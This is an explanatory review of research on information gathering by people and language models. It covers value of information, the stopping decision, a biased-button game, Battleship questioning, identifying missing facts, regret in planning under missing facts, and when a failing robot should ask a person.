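| Does it lay eggs? | 1 bit | 5 |
| Does it have gills? | 0.81 bits | 7.5 |
| Does it have feathers? | 0.81 bits | 2.5 |

The most informative question is not the most useful one here, because the swimmer has no reason to care which harmless animal is in the bay. The value of information depends only on distinctions that affect the choice, whereas information gain gives equal weight to those that don't. Information gain is still a sensible measure when the task is to name the animal, or when nobody yet knows how the information will be used.

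### When people stop looking

People often stop after very little evidence. The students who learned about gambles by pressing buttons typically pressed only 15 times in all before choosing. Ralph Hertwig and Timothy Pleskac suggested in 2010 that small samples are attractive partly because they make options look more different than they are, which makes choosing easier. In a choice between 3 points for certain and an 80% chance of 4, the true averages differ by 0.2 points. After five draws from the risky button, its observed average will typically differ from 3 by about 0.6 points. The choice will feel clearer than it should, and about 26% of the time the risky button will look worse even though its true average is higher.

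Stopping early can still be reasonable. Edward Vul and colleagues argued in 2014 that when sampling takes time, the best policy may be to decide from very few samples and move on. Suppose a bag is equally likely to hold 70% red marbles or 30%, and a player scores a point for correctly guessing which. Drawing a marble and putting it back takes 2 seconds, answering takes 10, and a new bag follows each answer. A player who goes with the majority colour averages about 3.5 points a minute with one draw per bag and 2.9 with three, although three draws raise accuracy from 70% to 78%.

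| Draws per bag | Right answers | Points per minute | Points per minute if a wrong answer loses 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| 1 | 70% | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 78% | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 87% | 2.2 | 1.6 |

If the player loses nothing for a wrong answer, drawing one marble from each bag is best. If the player loses 2 points, seven draws are best. Small samples are therefore defensible only when mistakes do little harm and the time saved has another use, so this argument would not excuse a doctor who skipped a quick, decisive test.

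People also look for information that should make no difference. Anthony Bastardi and Eldar Shafir showed in 1998 that people will delay a decision to learn a fact and then let it change their choice, even though it would not have done so had they known it from the start. For example, a doctor might order a laboratory test for a patient who has a 60% chance of infection and should be treated whatever the result. After waiting two days, the doctor may feel that the result ought to matter and leave the patient untreated if it is negative.

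### The biased button

People and models can differ in how well they collect evidence and how well they use it. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated the two with a game in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*. One of four buttons shows red 90% of the time and green otherwise, while the other three show each colour half the time. The player presses buttons between 2 and 15 times and then names the biased one. Some buttons are hidden on each round, so a player cannot always press the same one.

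Each button starts with a 25% chance of being the biased one. One red result raises that button's chance to 37.5%, and one green result lowers it to 6.25%. On average, the first press removes only about 0.10 of the 2 bits of uncertainty, so even a perfect player often fails. The best strategy is to press the available button that is currently most likely to be biased, and to name the most likely button at the end. This succeeds in 67.8% of games, averaged over all game lengths. The 46 people who completed the experiment played 100 games each and succeeded in about 61%.

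Guiomar and colleagues calculated how often a perfect reasoner would have succeeded after seeing only what a player saw. The difference between the optimal success rate and this rate is the loss from gathering evidence badly, and the difference between this rate and the player's actual success rate is the loss from using that evidence badly. The table gives both losses in percentage points.

| Player | Loss from gathering | Loss from using |
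|---|---|---|
| People | 1.5 | 5.8 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 7.3 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5, extended reasoning | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, extended reasoning | 4.1 | 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.9 | 3.0 |

People chose their presses almost perfectly but then drew worse conclusions than the evidence allowed. Several reasoning models matched or beat people at drawing conclusions, but every model gathered evidence less well than people did. The difference was statistically significant in every case except Gemini 2.5 Pro with extended reasoning. Across the eight models that Guiomar and colleagues tested at both levels of effort, extended reasoning reduced the loss from using evidence poorly by 10.9 points on average, and the loss from gathering it poorly by only 3.0. A shortage of reasoning does not explain this, since one small open model, gpt-oss-20b, wrote more when choosing a press than when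 naming the button.

In one of that model's transcripts, button C showed red in five of seven presses and button A in three of four. With little reasoning, the model wrote that C's first two presses were red and chose C. With more reasoning, it counted every result, found that A had the higher share of red, and correctly chose A. By Bayes' rule, A had a 44% chance of being the biased button and C had a 29% chance. But comparing shares is unreliable because it ignores the number of presses. A button that showed red on its only press has a higher share than one that showed red in eight of nine, but the second is about twelve times as likely to be the biased button.

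The conditions were not quite equal, because people used a screen that kept them from pressing hidden buttons, while the models typed a letter and sometimes wasted a round on an invalid choice. When Guiomar and colleagues left out games with such choices, extended reasoning still improved the models' use of evidence more than their gathering of it, but this does not show how much of the human advantage would remain. The number of presses was also fixed, so the game tested where players look but not when they stop. The models, which also included Gemini 2.5 and Grok 3 mini, date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may have closed a gap of a few points.

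*Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models, including GPT-4o, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, with 120 people on a version of the Iowa Gambling Task. In this older experiment, players draw repeatedly from four decks of cards and learn from the results of their choices. Two decks pay more at first, but their penalties make them worse in the long run. All five models did significantly better than the people, moving to the good decks sooner and choosing them more consistently.

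The two results are compatible because the games reward different things. Every card in the Iowa task wins or loses points, so a player gains by settling on a good deck quickly, and sampling worse decks lowers the score. In the button game, a press only provides evidence. The models may also have recognised the pattern of the Iowa task, which is famous, even though Li and colleagues reworded it and changed the payoffs to make memorised answers less useful.

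### Questions in Battleship

In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) let players ask questions in their own words, which is far less limiting than pressing a button. In their version of the board game Battleship, a captain has at most 40 shots to find four ships hidden on a grid of 64 squares. The captain can also ask a partner, who sees the whole board, up to 15 yes-or-no questions. Forty-two people played in pairs. Three models then played as captain on the same boards, with GPT-5 answering their questions.

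Grand and colleagues also added Bayesian calculations to help the models. A model proposed several questions, and software turned each into a short program, ran the programs on a sample of boards that fitted the evidence so far, and picked the question with the highest expected information gain. For shots, the software used the same sample to pick the square most likely to contain a ship. It decided whether to ask or shoot by comparing the chance of a hit now with 0.95 times the expected chance after one more question, where the multiplier allowed for the delay. If the best shot has a 40% chance of a hit, and a question would raise this to 70% or lower it to 30% with equal probability, the expected chance after the question is 50%. The captain should ask, because 0.95 × 50% is 47.5%, which is higher than 40%.

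The targeting score in the table combines the share of shots that hit with the share of ship squares found, and its maximum is 1. The calculations allowed for one wrong answer in ten, so no question could provide more than 0.53 bits of information.

| Captain | Targeting score | Average gain per question (bits) | Questions per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.615 | 0.351 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5 | 0.716 | 0.470 | 8.0 |
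| GPT-4o | 0.450 | 0.296 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4o, questions chosen by calculation | 0.471 | 0.476 | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o, full calculation | 0.782 | 0.513 | 15.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.367 | 0.242 | 14.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout, questions chosen by calculation | 0.393 | 0.469 | 14.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout, full calculation | 0.764 | 0.490 | 15.0 |

GPT-5 asked better questions than people and found the ships more efficiently. The two weaker models, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, asked nearly twice as many questions as people and still did much worse. About 15% of GPT-4o's questions and 19% of Llama 4 Scout's had no expected gain, compared with 3% of people's.

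Better questions alone hardly helped the weaker models, because a captain who cannot work out what an answer implies about the board gains little from it. When software calculated which questions to ask, both models gained more information per question than people did, but their scores rose by less than 0.03 and stayed well below the human average. They outscored people only when the software also chose their shots.

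A program that asked no questions and always shot at the most likely square scored 0.614, almost exactly the human average. People's questions seem only to have made up for their inability to compare thousands of possible boards. Pairs who asked more questions tended to score higher, but this may be because keener players both asked more and aimed more carefully. Human partners answered people's questions correctly 92.5% of the time, slightly less often than GPT-5 did.

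The same kind of help worked in a version of *Guess Who?* with 100 characters and eight questions. Seven questions could identify the character if each one halved the remaining candidates, so a limit of eight leaves little room for a poor one. When software chose both the questions and the final guess, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 62% to 90% and Llama 4 Scout's from 30% to 72%. All three models in these experiments are now old, and the results for GPT-5 suggest that newer ones need this help less.

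### Knowing how much is missing

Players in a game know that they lack information and roughly how much, but a model given an incomplete request has to work this out. Huang and colleagues define a set of facts as sufficient to complete the request if knowing them would leave only one possible answer, whatever their values are. The set is minimal if no smaller set is sufficient.

Gills, eggs and feathers together form a sufficient set for telling the shark, dolphin, penguin and turtle apart. The set is minimal because leaving out any one fact makes two of the animals indistinguishable: the penguin and turtle without feathers, the dolphin and turtle without eggs, and the shark and dolphin without gills. Someone who hears each answer before choosing the next question needs only two of the facts. They can ask about eggs first, then about feathers if the answer is yes or gills if it is no.

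Huang and colleagues built 5,251 problems from logic puzzles, school mathematics, gene regulation, medical guidelines and the game of Twenty Questions. They first showed models incomplete logic puzzles and asked how many facts were missing. The models called an incomplete puzzle complete only about 0.6% of the time. But when two or more facts were missing, they gave the right number less than half the time. When exactly two were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it.

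Identifying the missing facts was even harder. When models chose how many facts to name, none picked the right set more than 40% of the time for sets of two, or more than 20% for sets of three. Telling them the size of the set helped only a little. A model can therefore notice that information is missing, as in the tests of single responses, and still have a poor idea of what information it needs.

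When models could ask one question at a time, they often stopped before they had enough information to answer. In the mathematics problems, forcing models to ask for one fact at a time often led them to stop early and guess. Models that took more turns tended to get enough information more often, and this correlation was much stronger on puzzles with more missing facts. It does not prove that making a model ask more would help, since stronger models may both persist longer and ask better questions.

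When a model's first question was irrelevant but its second was relevant, it ended up with enough information nearly as often as when its first question was relevant. The gap was within 5 percentage points for 12 of 14 models. This comparison includes only cases where the second question was relevant, so it provides little evidence about cases where the model kept asking irrelevant questions.

In the medical problems, models that asked questions in the wrong order gave fewer correct final answers, even when they eventually obtained every fact they needed. Whether a patient's pelvic pain is acute or chronic, for example, determines which examination should come next. As in Battleship, some models also made poor use of good answers. When Huang and colleagues gave different models the same finished transcript of Twenty Questions, the stronger ones were more likely to name the right object.

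The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and several sizes of Qwen3. More recent models may be better at judging how much information is missing. No people attempted the problems, so the study cannot show whether people also underestimate how much is missing. It also treated all questions as equally burdensome, which makes stopping early look worse than it would if some answers required a blood test.

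### Facts that change a plan

Sufficient sets suit problems with one right answer. In planning, a missing fact may make one plan impossible, make another slightly worse, or have no effect. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, an early version of a continuing project, measure this with the regret from not knowing a fact. They define a plan's loss as 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise as the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to a maximum of 1. The regret is then

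regret = minimum over plans of max(loss if the fact is false, loss if it is true)

Suppose a van can take a short route that costs 100 or a long one that costs 120, and the short road may be closed. If the road is open, the short route has a loss of 0 and the long route has a loss of 0.2. If it is closed, the short route has a loss of 1 and the long route has a loss of 0. The long route is safer because its worst loss is 0.2, which is also the regret from not knowing whether the road is open.

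This measure can be used when the probabilities are unknown, but it can overstate how useful a question is. If the road has only a 1% chance of being closed, the short route has an expected loss of 0.01, so asking whether the road is closed is worth at most 0.01.

Not knowing a fact can cause no regret even when the fact affects the result. In one of Tang and colleagues' tasks, a factory has to blend candy, and out-of-date records give the wrong prices for some ingredients. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit but leaves the best blend unchanged, so a planner who knows everything else does not need to ask about it. The true price of maltose does change the best blend. Regret also depends on what else the planner knows. In a task with two vehicles, not knowing about a 25-minute limit on rides causes no regret by itself, but causes a regret of 0.141 once the planner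 knows the other hidden facts.

Tang and colleagues tested models on 43 such tasks, including delivery routes, staff rosters and flight schedules. Each model received a request and incomplete records, and could question a simulated staff member who knew the missing facts. Many facts that changed the best plan had a matching fact that sounded just as important but did not change it. For example, one vehicle had to be back by 10:00, which affected the best plan, and another by 10:40, which did not. In a second condition, the models received all the facts at the start.

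| Model | Questions per task | First plan could not be carried out | Average loss of first plan | Average loss with all facts given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

When the models had all the facts, only 5 to 28% of their plans were impossible to carry out, so most failures came from missing information rather than an inability to plan. GLM-5.3 Flash asked almost nothing. The three models that regularly asked questions uncovered 39 to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32 to 41% of the matching facts that didn't matter. Their questions were therefore only slightly better at finding the facts that mattered than questions about whatever sounded important.

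Asking more questions did not solve the problem. On one group of large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered. In those tasks, models learned the irrelevant facts at least as often as the relevant ones. With dozens of flights or clients and at most 15 replies, a model cannot ask about everything. It would have to work out which facts could change its plan, perhaps by checking which deadlines its draft plan barely meets.

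The test made asking questions harder than it often is in an office, because the simulated member of staff answered only questions about particular objects. Asking "Are there any other constraints?" revealed nothing. Tang and colleagues adopted this rule because a single general question could otherwise have revealed every hidden fact. But an experienced planner would probably start with that question, and a helpful colleague might answer it.

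Giving models up to two chances to revise a rejected plan reduced their average losses to between 0.42 and 0.62. Even GLM-5.3 Flash improved a great deal, because a rejection shows that something is wrong without the model having to ask. Real people made such repairs harder. When 19 participants played the member of staff in 79 sessions, 43% of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% for an ordinary language model playing the same part. Tang and colleagues therefore adjusted their simulated staff to behave more like the participants. A model tested only with obliging simulated users would seem better at recovering from mistakes than it would be with real users.

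The models are recent, but three are labeled "Flash", a name developers usually give to faster and cheaper versions, so the largest current models may do better. People in this study only answered questions and didn't make the plans, so there is no human figure for comparison.

### Whether to interrupt someone

Each question in these tests was free up to a limit. In Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, a question has a stated cost. A robot has failed at a task, such as lifting an object, and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. A correct repair costs 1, a wrong one costs 11 including the second attempt, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time. If the robot's diagnosis has probability p of being right, then

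cost of acting = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 11

cost of asking = 3 + 0.8 × 1 + 0.15 × (cost of acting) + 0.05 × 11

The third term covers the case where the answer is unhelpful and the robot has to fall back on its own diagnosis. If p is 40%, acting costs 7.0 and asking costs 5.4, so the robot should ask. If p is 80%, acting costs 3.0 and asking costs 4.8, so it should act. The two costs are equal when p is about 59%. If a question costs only 1, the robot should ask whenever p is below 82%. If a question costs 6, that threshold falls to 24%, and if it costs 10, the robot should never ask.

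Pathak and Krishna gave this choice to open models with 7 to 16 billion parameters that interpret both images and text. The models asked questions at about the same rate even when the penalty for asking changed fourfold. Their stated confidence barely predicted whether their diagnoses were right, so they could not have applied the threshold to individual cases. Small changes to the prompt affected the models' choices more than the evidence did. The researchers checked six combinations of model and failure type. In three of them, moving the option "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the beginning cut its use from 78–100% to 0–6%.

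Before asking questions, four models were no better at diagnosis than a rule that always names the most common cause. Asking raised their accuracy to between 70 and 81%, close to the reliability of the person answering.

A robot in this position should check its own sensors before interrupting anyone, since that may be an easier way to find out. When an object slipped from the robot's grip, the best program working from camera images identified the cause about 55% of the time, while one working from force measurements in the wrist and gripper was right 99% of the time. When the models received those measurements as a few lines of text, four of the six were right more often than they would have been by always naming the most common cause.

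The failures were simulated, and a script supplied the answers regardless of how the model worded its question, so the study tested whether models ask when they should, but not the quality of their questions. Larger models might respond to costs more sensibly. Until someone shows that they do, Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision to ask on a system's measured accuracy and on stated costs, which a developer can do with the formulas above and a record of past diagnoses.
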